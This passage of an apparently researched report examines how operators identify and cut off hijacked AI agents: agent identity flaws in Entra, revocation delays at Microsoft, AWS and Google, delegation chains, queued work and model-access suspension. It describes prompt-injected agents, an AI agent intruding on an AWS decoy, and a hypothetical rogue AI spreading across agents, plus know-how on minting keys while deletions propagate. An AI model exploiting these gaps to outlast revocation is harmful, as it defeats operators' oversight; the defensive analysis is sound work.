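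A separate flaw affected the Agent ID Administrator role, which Microsoft created only to manage agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, the report by the Silverfort researchers who discovered the flaw, found that someone with this role could take control of other software identities in the tenant, even ones unrelated to agents. That person would also gain any high-level permissions those identities had. Silverfort suggests that the permission check failed because Microsoft had built agent identities on the same objects as its older software identities.

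Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. Silverfort published its report on 23 April, according to SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges*. Silverfort found few customers using the role, but about 99% of their tenants had at least one highly privileged software identity. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. These figures cover only one security company's customers.

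The fix confined the role to agents, but its holder can still add credentials to any blueprint in the tenant. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* lists the role as the minimum required to disable an agent, so the account an administrator would use to shut off a hijacked agent is itself a valuable target for attackers.

Microsoft also lets administrators block whole groups of agents at once. One policy stops Entra from issuing tokens to any agent identity, another covers agents that have user accounts, and a third stops people from signing in to agents or acting through them. Microsoft recommends running each policy in a trial mode first to see what it would break. That takes time, so an operator would need to have the policies ready before a hijack.

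Detection was less developed. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Datadog in July 2026, all of Microsoft's automatic detections for risky agents were offline at that time. Administrators could search the logs themselves, but Entra recorded the creation of an agent identity as the addition of an ordinary software identity, so they had to check a separate field to see whether an agent was involved.

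### What attestation can show

Attestation is signed evidence about a program or the machine it runs on, such as proof that the assistant's software is unmodified and its private key is in protected hardware. Kasselman and colleagues want issuers to reassess attestation, along with other evidence, at every renewal.

Such evidence can reveal altered code, or a thief who tries to renew a copied credential on another computer. An agent steered by text its model has read still passes, because nothing else about it has changed. An operator could add a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions to detect changes to them. But the rest of the conversation changes with every message, search result and file, so nobody can approve its fingerprint in advance.

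A perfect signed record of everything the model had read would include the supplier's hidden instructions, but someone would still have to recognise that the employee had not given them. A behaviour monitor like the one Li and colleagues built can help, but it can be wrong in ways that a software fingerprint cannot.

### Hijacked agents with valid identities

Verifiable identity is therefore much better at some hijacks than others. In this table, the operator uses agent identities with key-bound tokens.

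| Situation | What the service sees | What identity contributes |
|---|---|---|
| An injected message steers the agent | A valid agent acting for a valid user | A way to refuse that agent once someone notices, and a record of what it did |
| A thief copies a token but not its key | A token without the right proof | Refusal of the thief's requests |
| A thief has a secret shared by many agents | Any of those agents, whichever the thief chooses | Little, until the operator removes the shared secret |
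| A criminal registers an agent | A valid agent with a new operator | The operator's name, if the registrar checked it |
| A rogue AI works through several companies' agents | Unrelated agents with legitimate operators | Someone to contact about each agent, but no sign that the agents are connected |

South and colleagues argue that permissions on files, databases and other resources, rather than identity, should limit the harm from an agent that someone has tricked or that misbehaves for any other reason. Identity supports those permissions, because a service that recognises an employee's AI assistant can give it less access than the employee has.

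Verified identity could also make hijacks worse. If services give verified agents more access than unknown ones, a verified agent becomes more useful to a hijacker. For example, a hospital's verified agent is a better target if an insurer pays its claims without checking them. Services should use identity to decide whose rules to apply, and still check whether the request makes sense.

There is still a good case for verifiable agent identity, even though it does not prevent the most common form of steering. Without it, an operator facing a hijack may have to choose between locking out an employee and leaving the attacker with access. An operator who can revoke the agent's access alone can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake leaves one person without an assistant for an hour.

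### Privacy

An identity that names the agent, its operator and its user reveals more than most tasks require. A paper supplier, for example, needs to know that a company will pay, but not which employee asked for the order. If services all receive the same identifiers, they could compare records and track a person across the web. The OpenID provider may learn even more, because services rely on it to validate tokens.

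South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as a partial remedy. These are signed statements from which the holder can reveal only the relevant parts. An employee's assistant could prove that it may spend up to $200 for the company without disclosing her name. She could also have separate credentials for her work and personal assistants, so that neither reveals the other. However, verifiable credentials would need more work to match, on a large scale, OpenID Connect's well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens.

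Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens, and logging a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the full token. Where even the token's contents are too revealing, they prefer an opaque token, a string that the service can interpret only by asking the issuer. This hides the user's details from anyone who finds the token, but the issuer learns about every check.

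Privacy can slow down a revocation. Suppose an agent uses a different identifier with each service, so that the mail provider and the cloud provider can't link its activity. If the mail provider detects a hijack, it can't tell the cloud provider which agent to refuse. Only the issuer or operator knows that both identifiers belong to the same agent, so one of those two has to warn the cloud provider. The delay is reasonable in exchange for privacy, as long as the issuer or operator has someone available at any hour to pass on the warning.

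### Gatekeeping

Verifiable identity could also give a few companies control over who may run an agent. A website might accept agents only from large vendors, or leave the decision to the company that filters its traffic. Either policy could block a student's home-made agent, a small competitor's agent or a disabled person's browsing tool, even if it had caused no harm.

South's paper for the OpenID Foundation gives the main opposing argument, that authenticating bots helps to keep the web open. Some agents operate a browser as a person would and bypass the controls that services have built for software. If websites can't distinguish useful agents of this kind from harmful ones, they may block them all or put more pages behind logins. South and colleagues similarly argue that a social media site that requires proof of age could admit agents acting for verified adults, when it would otherwise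 have to exclude all agents.

Web Bot Auth reduces central control over identity, because operators can publish their own keys without buying an identity from a registry. But a signature only shows whose bot it is. The website, or the company that filters its traffic, still decides which bots to admit, and it may treat a signed bot from a small operator with no reputation no better than an unsigned one. Rules for who qualifies, with reasons for refusals and a way to appeal, would address this problem more directly than any change to the signature.

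Identity systems raise less concern within a company than on the public web, since an employer is entitled to decide which agents use its accounts. Public web services might demand identification even for reading a page that anyone can open in a browser. A sensible compromise would be to require identification for actions such as moving money or changing an account, but not for reading.

### Agents that never register

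The people and systems most likely to misuse an agent have the least reason to identify it. A rogue AI could run its own software on a rented server and log in to a service with a stolen password, appearing to be a human customer. Older agents can also go unidentified for innocent reasons. Microsoft notes that earlier versions of its tools created agents as ordinary applications, some of which are labeled as agents but have no agent identity.

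Strict rules on agent identities can increase the number of hidden agents. Microsoft warns that if a company blocks these identities, its teams may build agents with generic software identities instead, which makes the agents harder to tell apart from other programs. An operator that wants its agents registered has to make registration easier than the alternatives.

The usual reply is that services can give unidentified callers less access. As more legitimate agents identify themselves, the remaining automated traffic becomes more suspicious, and a service can slow it down or ask for more proof. This works for agents that are recognisably software, but it works badly for agents that imitate people, because the service must then ask its human users to prove they are human.

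South and colleagues discuss personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a person, and suggest linking each agent to a verified person. That would make it harder for one attacker to pose as thousands of customers. It would also bring back the privacy problem for everyone, including people who never use an agent. It would not catch a hijacked agent working in an employee's own browser, where she has already signed in and proved that she is a person.

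## How revocation reaches the services an agent uses

In the office assistant example, the administrator orders the assistant's access revoked at 10:10, and the last service stops accepting its tokens at 10:25. This delay occurs even if the order is clear and every credential is on the operator's list, because notice of the revocation has to travel from the issuer to the services that must refuse the agent. The issuer and the services usually run on different computers.

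For the assistant's mail access, the order travels like this:

1. The administrator tells the mail provider's authorization server to revoke the assistant's access.
2. The server records the revocation and refuses the assistant's next attempt to renew its token.
3. The mail service finds out about the revocation, or the current access token expires.
4. Every machine that handles mail requests stops accepting the token.
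5. Other programs finish or cancel the work that the assistant passed to them before 10:10.

The first two steps can take seconds. The next two can take minutes or hours, and the last can take days if the assistant has scheduled something for later.

### Why a revoked token can still work

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes two common designs for access tokens. One is the opaque token, which a service can read only by querying the issuer. The issuer revokes it by deleting its record of the token, so the next lookup fails.

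A self-contained token holds the permissions itself, along with the issuer's signature. When the assistant presents one, the mail service checks the signature against the issuer's public key and confirms that the token names this service and has not expired. These checks give the same result at 10:11, after the revocation, as they did at 10:09. Revocation changes a record on the issuer's server but doesn't change the token, and none of the checks uses that record.

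Companies choose self-contained tokens because services that use them keep working when the issuer is slow or down. But the issuer may be unable to revoke such a token unless it adds another way to warn the services.

### Ways to tell a service

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, is the oldest OAuth standard for revocation. It covers only the client's request to the issuer to invalidate a token. If the client sends a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval, provided it can revoke access tokens. Lodderstedt's final draft of the standard calls the invalidation immediate but allows for a delay in which some servers have been informed and others haven't. The standard leaves it to each issuer to decide how to inform them.

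Online checking, also called introspection, removes most of that delay. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) lets a service check with the issuer whether a token is still active. If 1,000 agents each make 100 calls a minute, checking every call requires about 1,667 queries a second. A service that reuses each answer for a minute cuts this to about 17 queries a second, but may accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

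An issuer can also publish a revocation list. Parecki mentions a draft standard for compressed lists of token statuses, which services download and check locally. At one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. A service that downloads the list every five minutes can miss revocations made since its last download.

With pushed events, the issuer notifies services when it revokes access. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one company sends signed security messages to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific messages, such as a notice that a user's session has ended. A service can receive messages as they are issued or collect them at intervals.

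| Method | Longest delay | Load | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | The token's remaining lifetime | None | The agent works normally until then |
| Asking the issuer at every request | One network exchange | One query per request | If the issuer is down, the service must refuse everyone or accept unchecked tokens |
| Asking and reusing the answer | The time the service keeps the answer | One query per token in each period | The same, once the stored answers run out |
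| Revocation list | The interval between downloads | One download per service in each period | A service that can't fetch a new list keeps using the old one |
| Pushed event | Seconds to minutes | One message per service for each revocation | A service that misses the message goes on accepting the token |

An operator can combine these methods. The purchasing service might query the issuer before every order, because orders are rare and expensive, while the mail service relies on pushed events, with a 15-minute token lifetime in case an event gets lost.

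### One request for all of a user's tokens

A revocation request under RFC 7009 identifies a single token, which is awkward in an emergency because the security team may not have a copy of it. In a draft specification, Parecki, an engineer at Okta, proposed a request that identifies the user instead. A security tool or the company's login provider sends it to each authorization server. The server must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make her sign in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate her access tokens, but the draft makes this optional because services can check self-contained tokens without contacting the server, which makes those tokens hard to invalidate.

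The server replies with code 204 once it has accepted the request and begun the work, so the tokens may still work when the reply arrives. The February 2026 version added an optional second message, a CAEP event that the server sends when it has finished.

The draft suits a stolen employee account better than a hijacked agent. Cutting off the assistant for 200 employees would take 200 requests to every issuer involved, and each request would sign an employee out of all her devices. An employee who didn't know why might then sign in and reconnect the assistant. The draft also has no official standing, because Parecki submitted it as an individual and it expired in August 2026 without the IETF's endorsement.

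### Microsoft: minutes, an hour or a day

Microsoft runs one of the largest systems of pushed events, called continuous access evaluation (CAE). Entra uses it to send events to services such as Exchange (mail), SharePoint (files) and Teams (chat). CAE entered public preview in October 2020 and became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

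Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists the events that trigger a cut-off: an administrator disables or deletes the account, resets its password, revokes all its refresh tokens or turns on multifactor authentication for the user, or Microsoft's detection system gives a high risk score. Exchange then refuses the next request, even if the token has hours left, and sends the client back to Entra, which prompts the user to sign in again.

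Microsoft aims for revocation to reach services in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Rules about network location take effect instantly, because the service itself checks the address of each request. These rules can stop a thief who uses a copied token from elsewhere, but not an attacker who steers the agent itself.

If the administrator tries to stop the assistant by changing an access policy or removing an account from a group, the change may not take effect for up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates. Microsoft advises administrators in a hurry to revoke the user's sessions as well. CAE also doesn't support guest accounts, and people who are editing a document together may keep access until they close it.

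Clients that support CAE receive tokens lasting up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, considers the one-hour token the weaker option because Entra can stop it only at renewal. Office 365 for IT Pros, in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), is more doubtful about longer lifetimes because the argument for them depends on applications supporting CAE.

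Whether the short or the long token is safer depends on how often revocation events fail to arrive. When access is revoked, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token has 14 hours. If events take 15 minutes to work, the long token leaves access open longer on average than the short one once more than about 1 event in 55 fails completely. Microsoft's page gives no failure rate.

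Support for CAE is spreading to services that coding agents use. One is Azure DevOps, which stores and builds program code. Without CAE, it could take up to an hour to notice that an account had been deleted, according to Microsoft's documentation. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced CAE support for Azure DevOps in August 2025, with all customers due to have it by mid-December.

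### AWS and Google: deleted keys that still work

AWS's access system, IAM, is eventually consistent, meaning a change made in one place takes time to appear everywhere. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to check that a change has spread before relying on it. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* gives the delay as a few seconds.

Eduard Agavriloae of the security company OFFENSAI showed in 2025 that an attacker could still use an AWS key to create new credentials for about four seconds after the key was deleted. Creating a key takes one request, so software that watches for the deletion can make a replacement in time. An administrator who deletes the original key without checking for new ones would miss it. Sonrai Security notes that an attacker with the right permissions could in theory also detect and reverse changes to those permissions.

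AWS roles need a different procedure. A program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. To cut off existing sessions, an administrator attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to sessions begun before a chosen time. Like other IAM changes, the rule takes a little time to spread. It also doesn't affect later sessions, so an agent that can still take on the role can start a new one.

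Google's ordinary API keys took far longer to stop working in an independent test. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports ten trials that Leon ran for the security company Aikido, each time deleting a key and continuing to send three to five requests a second. The last successful request came after about 8 minutes in the fastest trial and 23 in the slowest, with a median of around 16.

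The success rate of requests using the deleted key didn't fall steadily during that time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, apparently because some requests reached servers that hadn't yet received the deletion. A thief could therefore keep sending requests until one succeeded. Google's console displays a message that a deleted key no longer works. Leon reported the delay to Google, which closed the report without a fix. Google documents that IAM is eventually consistent, but Leon found no documentation of this delay for API keys.

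| Provider and action | Time until refusal | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: revoke a user's sessions, with CAE | Near real time, at most about 15 minutes | Microsoft |
| Microsoft: the same, without CAE | Up to an hour by default | Microsoft |
| Microsoft: change a policy or group | Up to a day | Microsoft |
| AWS: delete an access key | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae's test, as Leon reports it |
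| Google: delete an ordinary API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon's test |
| Google: delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon's test |
| Google: delete a service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon's test |

Leon ran few trials and kept his request rate low, so the true maximum could be longer. Google can spread the deletion of some other credentials within seconds on the same global scale, so the long delay for ordinary keys is a design choice. Leon recommends treating the deletion of an ordinary key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's use during that time.

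### Delivered but not enforced

A pushed revocation event can reach its receiver without stopping the agent. Large companies often place gateways between agents and tools, and each gateway may keep its own copy of what an agent is allowed to do. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement from the receiver, which then stores the message. The gateways start refusing the agent only after that, and someone must then watch for a set period to confirm that none of the agent's actions took effect.

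The researchers built a test system on 16 rented servers with Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, leaving everything else running. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so delivery looked successful from Keycloak's side. Its four gateways kept accepting the agent, and 112 of 225 test calls changed a file or database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of servers. With the connection working, the gateways refused every call.

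The share was nearly 50% because, by design, the blocked receiver controlled half of the gateways. The experiment shows that an operator who relies on the acknowledgement would miss such a fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault happens.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a GPT-4.1 mini agent that chose its own actions, and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation message stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes. Refusals evidently made the agent give up sooner, though an attacker could instruct it to persist. The agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks across the whole experiment, so the results are better evidence of what it attempts after revocation than of what it can finish.

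A second delivery route doesn't necessarily fix the fault. Keycloak, for example, stops holding a pushed message for later collection once the receiver has acknowledged it. The issuer would need to treat the revocation as unfinished until each gateway confirms that it is refusing the agent. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, with a fifth cut off from updates, pushing events with an independent repair route let through 98% fewer outdated calls than regularly checking a log. This took about eight messages per gateway, but when half the gateways were cut off, the number of messages exceeded the researchers' limit.

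### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Delegation makes it harder to decide whom to refuse. Suppose the office assistant and a bookkeeping agent use the same quote agent, which compares suppliers' prices. The quote agent uses a currency agent run by another company.

```
               operator
              /        \
             v          v
       assistant     bookkeeper
              \        /
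               v      v
             quote agent
                  |
                  v
           currency agent
          (another company)
```

If the operator withdraws the link from the assistant to the quote agent, the quote agent still has a valid source of authority in the bookkeeper. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for such cases. An agent should lose its authority only if every path from the operator to it runs through the withdrawn link. In symbols, for a link *e* in a graph *G*:

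```
agents cut off = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here `reach` means the set of agents that the operator can get to by following the arrows. The software computes this set with and without the link, and cuts off any agent that appears only when the link is included.

A simpler system might revoke everything below the withdrawn link, or everything below it that belongs to the same company. The results differ:

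| What the operator withdraws | VERA's rule cuts off | Everything below | Everything below, in one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's link to the quote agent | Nobody | Quote and currency agents | Quote agent |
| Both links to the quote agent | Quote and currency agents | Quote and currency agents | Quote agent |
| The operator's link to the assistant | The assistant | Assistant, quote and currency agents | Assistant and quote agent |

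Revoking too much stops the bookkeeper's work for no reason, while revoking only within one company can leave the currency agent active after its authority has gone. In the second row, withdrawing either link alone cuts off nobody, so a system that works out the effect of each link separately and adds the results would wrongly cut off nobody. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

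Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of 25 workflow cases built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents, and simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the link was correct in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one company was correct in 49.0%. VERA was correct every time, but the researchers used VERA's own rule to define the correct answer, so this shows only that the software applies the rule correctly. They also wrote the workflows themselves. Of 18 graphs they extracted from other people's LangGraph applications, 8 had an agent with more than one source of authority.

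The rule can leave a hijacked agent running. The assistant may have passed the attacker's instructions to the quote agent before the operator acted, and the bookkeeper's valid link would then keep the quote agent active. VERA determines which agents still have permission, but not which ones have read the attacker's instructions. An operator who suspects that the instructions have spread should suspend the shared agent itself and accept the interruption.

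The services also need to know which links exist. In VERA, each company signs its delegations and each agent's owner signs a list of the links it has accepted, so another company can check a revocation without asking a central server. This check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. VERA's design does not cover delivering the revocation, so the delays described above still apply.

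Subramanian and Sengupta describe a simpler emergency stop for their chained tokens. The traveller revokes the coordinating agent's grant, and a booking service that follows the chain back finds the revocation and refuses the flight agent's request. This works only if the service checks the status of every grant in the chain, which the OAuth token exchange standard doesn't require.

### Work that continues after the grant is gone

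Suppose that at 10:05 the hijacked assistant tells the purchasing service to place an order at 18:00. The service checks the assistant's token, accepts the job and queues it. By 10:25 every token has stopped working. The service still places the order at 18:00, because it checks permission only when it accepts a job.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine this problem. An agent can leave behind scheduled jobs, reservations, sub-agents with separate credentials, and requests for another service to call back later. None of them necessarily needs the original token again. The usual signs that an agent has stopped therefore prove less than they seem to:

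| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A task service accepts a cancellation | The service has received the request or tried to act on it | The task finishes first, or its sub-agents continue |
| The assistant's program exits | That program has stopped | The purchasing service runs the queued order |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials derived from it still work |
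| One service reports an empty queue | That service had nothing waiting at that moment | A message already on its way arrives afterwards |

Cancellation is only a request in both MCP and A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other. Zhu and Wang accept this, since a remote service may already have done something irreversible. Their aim is to establish that one withdrawn grant can no longer cause anything new, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. It takes several steps:

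1. The issuer permanently retires the grant, so that nobody can create new permissions under it.
2. Each service installs a fence, a check at the last point before an action takes effect. The fence refuses any action that relies on the retired grant, including actions the service accepted earlier.
3. Each service lists what it allowed before the fence was in place.
4. The services match every message sent under the grant with a record of its arrival, refusal or expiry. This catches a message travelling between two empty queues.
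5. Work that also has permission from another source can continue, but only after a fresh decision that doesn't rely on the retired grant.

The outcome is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't reply, the outcome stays indeterminate, however long the operator waits. This is sensible for a hijack, because a service that doesn't reply may never have received the order.

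In the tests, cancellation alone let a scheduled action through in both runs that used it. Retiring the grant without a fence also let the action through. With a fence, the system blocked the action in both runs, and again when a program restarted or an outdated process tried to act. All 17 test cases ended as the researchers had specified, and a separate checker rejected 44 deliberately corrupted records. No outside provider took part, so the tests support the logic of the design but don't show how quickly real companies could install fences.

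The fence that blocks a revoked agent's pending actions has to be at the service that carries them out, which the operator usually doesn't control. Until purchasing services offer such a fence, an operator has to check each service for queued jobs, schedules and reservations, and cancel them by hand. None of these methods can undo payments that have already gone out or messages that strangers have read.

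### When the issuer is down

During an outage at the issuer, a hijacked agent's access depends on how each service treats tokens it can't check. If the mail service queries the issuer at every request and refuses any token it can't check, the hijacked assistant loses access, along with every other program. If the service accepts unchecked tokens to keep the company running, the assistant keeps its access, and an attacker who can overload the issuer can delay revocation.

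With self-contained tokens, the assistant stops when its current token expires, which could take more than a day with a 28-hour token. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents longer-lived tokens as a way to keep applications working through problems with Entra. These tokens would also keep a hijacked agent working if those problems stopped Entra from sending events.

The operator therefore needs a way to block the agent without going through the issuer. It could stop the agent's software, close its network connection or block its identifier at the company's own gateways. None of these stops a thief who has copied the token and calls the mail service directly, so the operator should also know how to reach each important provider during an outage.

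### When the agent has created new credentials

Revoking a token can at best end the tokens issued from the same approval. It doesn't affect a cloud key that the hijacked agent created at 9:30. Rapid7's *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* warns that attackers hide continued access in permission policies, in small programs running in the cloud account, and in login sessions from other systems. These can remain after the company believes the incident is over.

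A deleted key can keep working for a few seconds while the deletion propagates, and the agent could use it to create another. It is safer to start by blocking the agent's identity from creating credentials or taking on roles, using a rule that the identity has no permission to change. The administrator then waits until a test request fails, deletes the known keys, and searches for new ones after the longest expected delay has passed. An earlier search could miss a key that the agent creates moments later, or one that the console doesn't show yet.

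The extra wait gives the hijacker a little more time to use the existing key, so if the operator controls the agent's software, the administrator should stop it in the meantime. An agent that was never allowed to create credentials can't exploit this gap.

### Revocation as sabotage

Parecki notes that global revocation makes new denial-of-service attacks possible, because one request can sign a user out everywhere. Someone who stole the security tool's credential could send such a request for every employee. The attack would be obvious in the logs, but employees would already be signed out and unable to work.

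An attacker might do this during a hijack, because administrators who are busy signing in again can't revoke the assistant's access. A rogue AI working through a company's agents would have the same reason to lock out the people trying to stop it.

As its main protection, the draft recommends that each revocation credential permit only revocation, and only for users of one company. It also recommends signed requests that expire after five minutes, each with a unique identifier so that nobody can replay it. VERA applies a similar limit to delegation links, and in the LangGraph tests it rejected all 500 revocations from companies without authority over the link.

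These protections don't help if the attacker gets the defender to revoke access. A competitor could email the office assistant an obvious attack, expecting the monitor to detect it and shut the assistant down. The attack doesn't have to steer the model. If the operator revokes access automatically after any alarm, any outsider with the assistant's email address could stop the operator's purchasing.

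Restoring access can take longer than removing it. Microsoft says that after an administrator disables and then re-enables a user's account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Even if someone corrects a false alarm within a minute, an employee could be without email for more than half an hour.

Requiring two people to approve every revocation would prevent much of this abuse, but it would delay revocation in real hijacks. It makes more sense to require stronger safeguards for revocations that would cause larger outages. A monitor or a single administrator should be able to suspend one agent for one user immediately, while revoking access for the whole company should require a second person and a separate emergency account that ordinary revocation requests can't affect.

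## Cutting off compute and model access

Revoking a token blocks new requests, but a server that the hijacked agent already started can keep running without making any. The agent also depends on a model, which usually runs on another company's computers. The operator therefore has to shut down the server and cut off the agent's access to the model.

If the operator shuts down only the machine, anyone who copied the model key can still run another agent at the company's expense. Disabling only the key does not stop ordinary programs that the agent has already started.

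Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which an intruder used a company's AWS server to mine cryptocurrency. The server normally passed requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling AI models. Cutting off the server's access to Bedrock would not have stopped the mining, which needs processing power but no language model. It also would not stop an agent whose model runs on the server itself.

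### What a deleted key leaves running

A cloud provider checks a key when a program asks to start a server. The server then runs without the key until someone shuts it down. Programs on the server may be able to get new temporary credentials through a role attached to it, and an attacker may be able to log in with a password that the cloud provider never issued.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that the attacker in a break-in on 28 November 2025 began with stolen AWS credentials and used language models to automate much of the work. The attacker had administrator rights in under ten minutes and went on to use 19 identities. According to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), these came from 14 sessions under six roles and from five user accounts. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* adds that the attacker made new keys for existing users and created a new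 administrator.

The attacker also called models through Bedrock and tried five times to rent a large machine with graphics processors. AWS had none free, so the attacker started an older type. This machine ran a public web page for executing code. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* points out that the page gave the attacker a way in without AWS credentials. Deleting the original key would therefore not have cut off this access.

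An administrator facing a similar case has to stop five things, in this order:

1. The key. Block it from creating credentials, taking on roles or starting machines, and then delete it.
2. Role sessions. For every role the key could use, deny all sessions that have already begun.
3. Running machines. Turn off any rule that automatically replaces a stopped machine, disconnect the machines from the network, copy their disks for the investigation, and shut them down. The search has to cover every region where the provider has data centres, including those the company never uses.
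4. Scheduled jobs. Remove timers, small cloud programs that run on request, and queued work.
5. New accounts. Disable every user, key and role that the agent created after the hijack began.

The order matters because a key can open sessions, sessions can start machines, and machines can schedule jobs. But a new administrator account can do all of these things, so the administrator should disable any such account as soon as they find it. They then have to repeat the whole list until a search finds nothing new.

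Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that an intruder took 94 actions on an AWS decoy in 12.7 minutes. The intruder created scheduled tasks to keep its access and asked for a Bedrock key. AWS has moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent.

### Suspending model access

Model providers commonly let a customer divide its account into projects, each with its own API keys. The customer can disable a key or close a project, and the provider can suspend the customer's whole account.

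| What someone suspends | What stops | What the hijacker may still use |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Every program that uses that key | Another key that the agent can read |
| A project | Every key in the project | Keys from the company's other projects |
| The customer | All the company's work with that provider | Other providers, or the same model bought through a cloud company |

The last row matters because some models are available from several sellers. A company that calls Claude through Bedrock does so through an Amazon account, so suspending its Anthropic account doesn't stop those calls. Some providers also accept large batches of requests to process later, and the operator should cancel these batches separately. A provider may continue to accept a disabled key for a few seconds or several minutes.

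A model provider can see more of a hijack than most other services can. If a supplier's hidden instructions make an agent forward an invoice, the mail service receives only the forwarding request, but the model provider receives the whole conversation at every turn, including the hidden instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. It also has the API key, the network address and the volume of use. However, it may not keep the text for long, and its contract may restrict who can read it.

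Even a provider that can read the text can struggle to tell a real attack from an authorized test, because companies hire people to attack their networks as a test, and these people also use AI agents. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) notes that some models show no visible safeguards when an attacker describes the work as such a test.

Providers catch some attackers. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data and extort the owners. By then, the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month. That criminal was Anthropic's own user, whereas in a hijack the provider must notice a change in an honest customer's behaviour.

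### What a gateway hides

Many companies send all their model requests through a gateway, a program that forwards requests from many agents using the company's own provider key. LiteLLM is a widely used example. If 50 agents use one gateway, the provider may see only one customer with one key and one network address. The provider can read the hijacked agent's conversation, but it can't block that agent without blocking the other 49.

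The company can refuse one agent's requests at the gateway, provided the gateway gives each agent a separate key. The gateway could also attach the agent's identifier to each request it forwards, so that the provider could tell the company which agent looked suspicious.

This makes the gateway worth attacking. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo says such gateways handle identity, model access, prompts, logs and policy (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One gateway can also hold keys for several providers, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the operator can't rely on it to refuse anyone or keep accurate logs. The operator then has to disable the gateway's key at every provider, which stops all 50 agents.

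Companies without a gateway can also lack records. Bedrock, for example, logs the text of model calls only if the customer chooses to. The attacker in the Sysdig case checked that logging was off before calling any models. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, attackers who find logging turned on try to disable it.

### Why operators hesitate

If the office assistant shares a model account with the company's customer-support chat, suspending the account leaves customers without answers. An administrator who isn't sure the alert is real will probably want to investigate first.

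This can be a reasonable choice. Suppose an investigation takes an hour. Suspending the account now costs an hour of legitimate work, *C*, whether or not the hijack is real. If it is real, with probability *p*, suspension also prevents an hour of damage, *H*. Acting at once is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / *H*

If a hijacked assistant would do $10,000 of damage in that hour and an outage of the shared account would cost $8,000, the administrator should wait unless the alert is at least 80% likely to be right. If the assistant had its own account and suspending it would cost only $200, a 2% chance that the alert is right would be enough to justify doing so.

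In practice, administrators don't know these numbers, and they may weigh them unevenly. People notice an outage caused by a false alarm and ask who ordered the shutdown, but the damage from an extra hour of hijacking may never be traced to the decision to wait. An operator can reduce this bias by writing down in advance which alerts justify suspending which agent.

### Separate accounts and spending caps

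Giving each agent its own model project and cloud account limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes a hijack easier to notice, because a sudden rise in usage stands out more in a small account than in a large shared one.

Giving an agent its own cloud account also makes it easier to deal with credentials that nobody has found yet. AWS lets a company's central account impose rules on every identity in the accounts below it, so an administrator can block all new machines and credentials in the agent's account with one rule. The rule would apply even to an administrator identity that the attacker had secretly created. It doesn't stop machines that are already running, so someone still has to shut them down.

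Some hosting services separate individual tasks as well. AWS's AgentCore service runs each agent session in a small virtual machine with its own processor, memory and files. An operator could end one employee's hijacked session without interrupting anyone else's, although the sessions might still share a model account.

Separate accounts take more work to set up and pay for, and one per agent may be impractical for a company with hundreds of short-lived agents. The company could instead have agents that do similar work share an account, or use a gateway that issues each agent its own key and budget.

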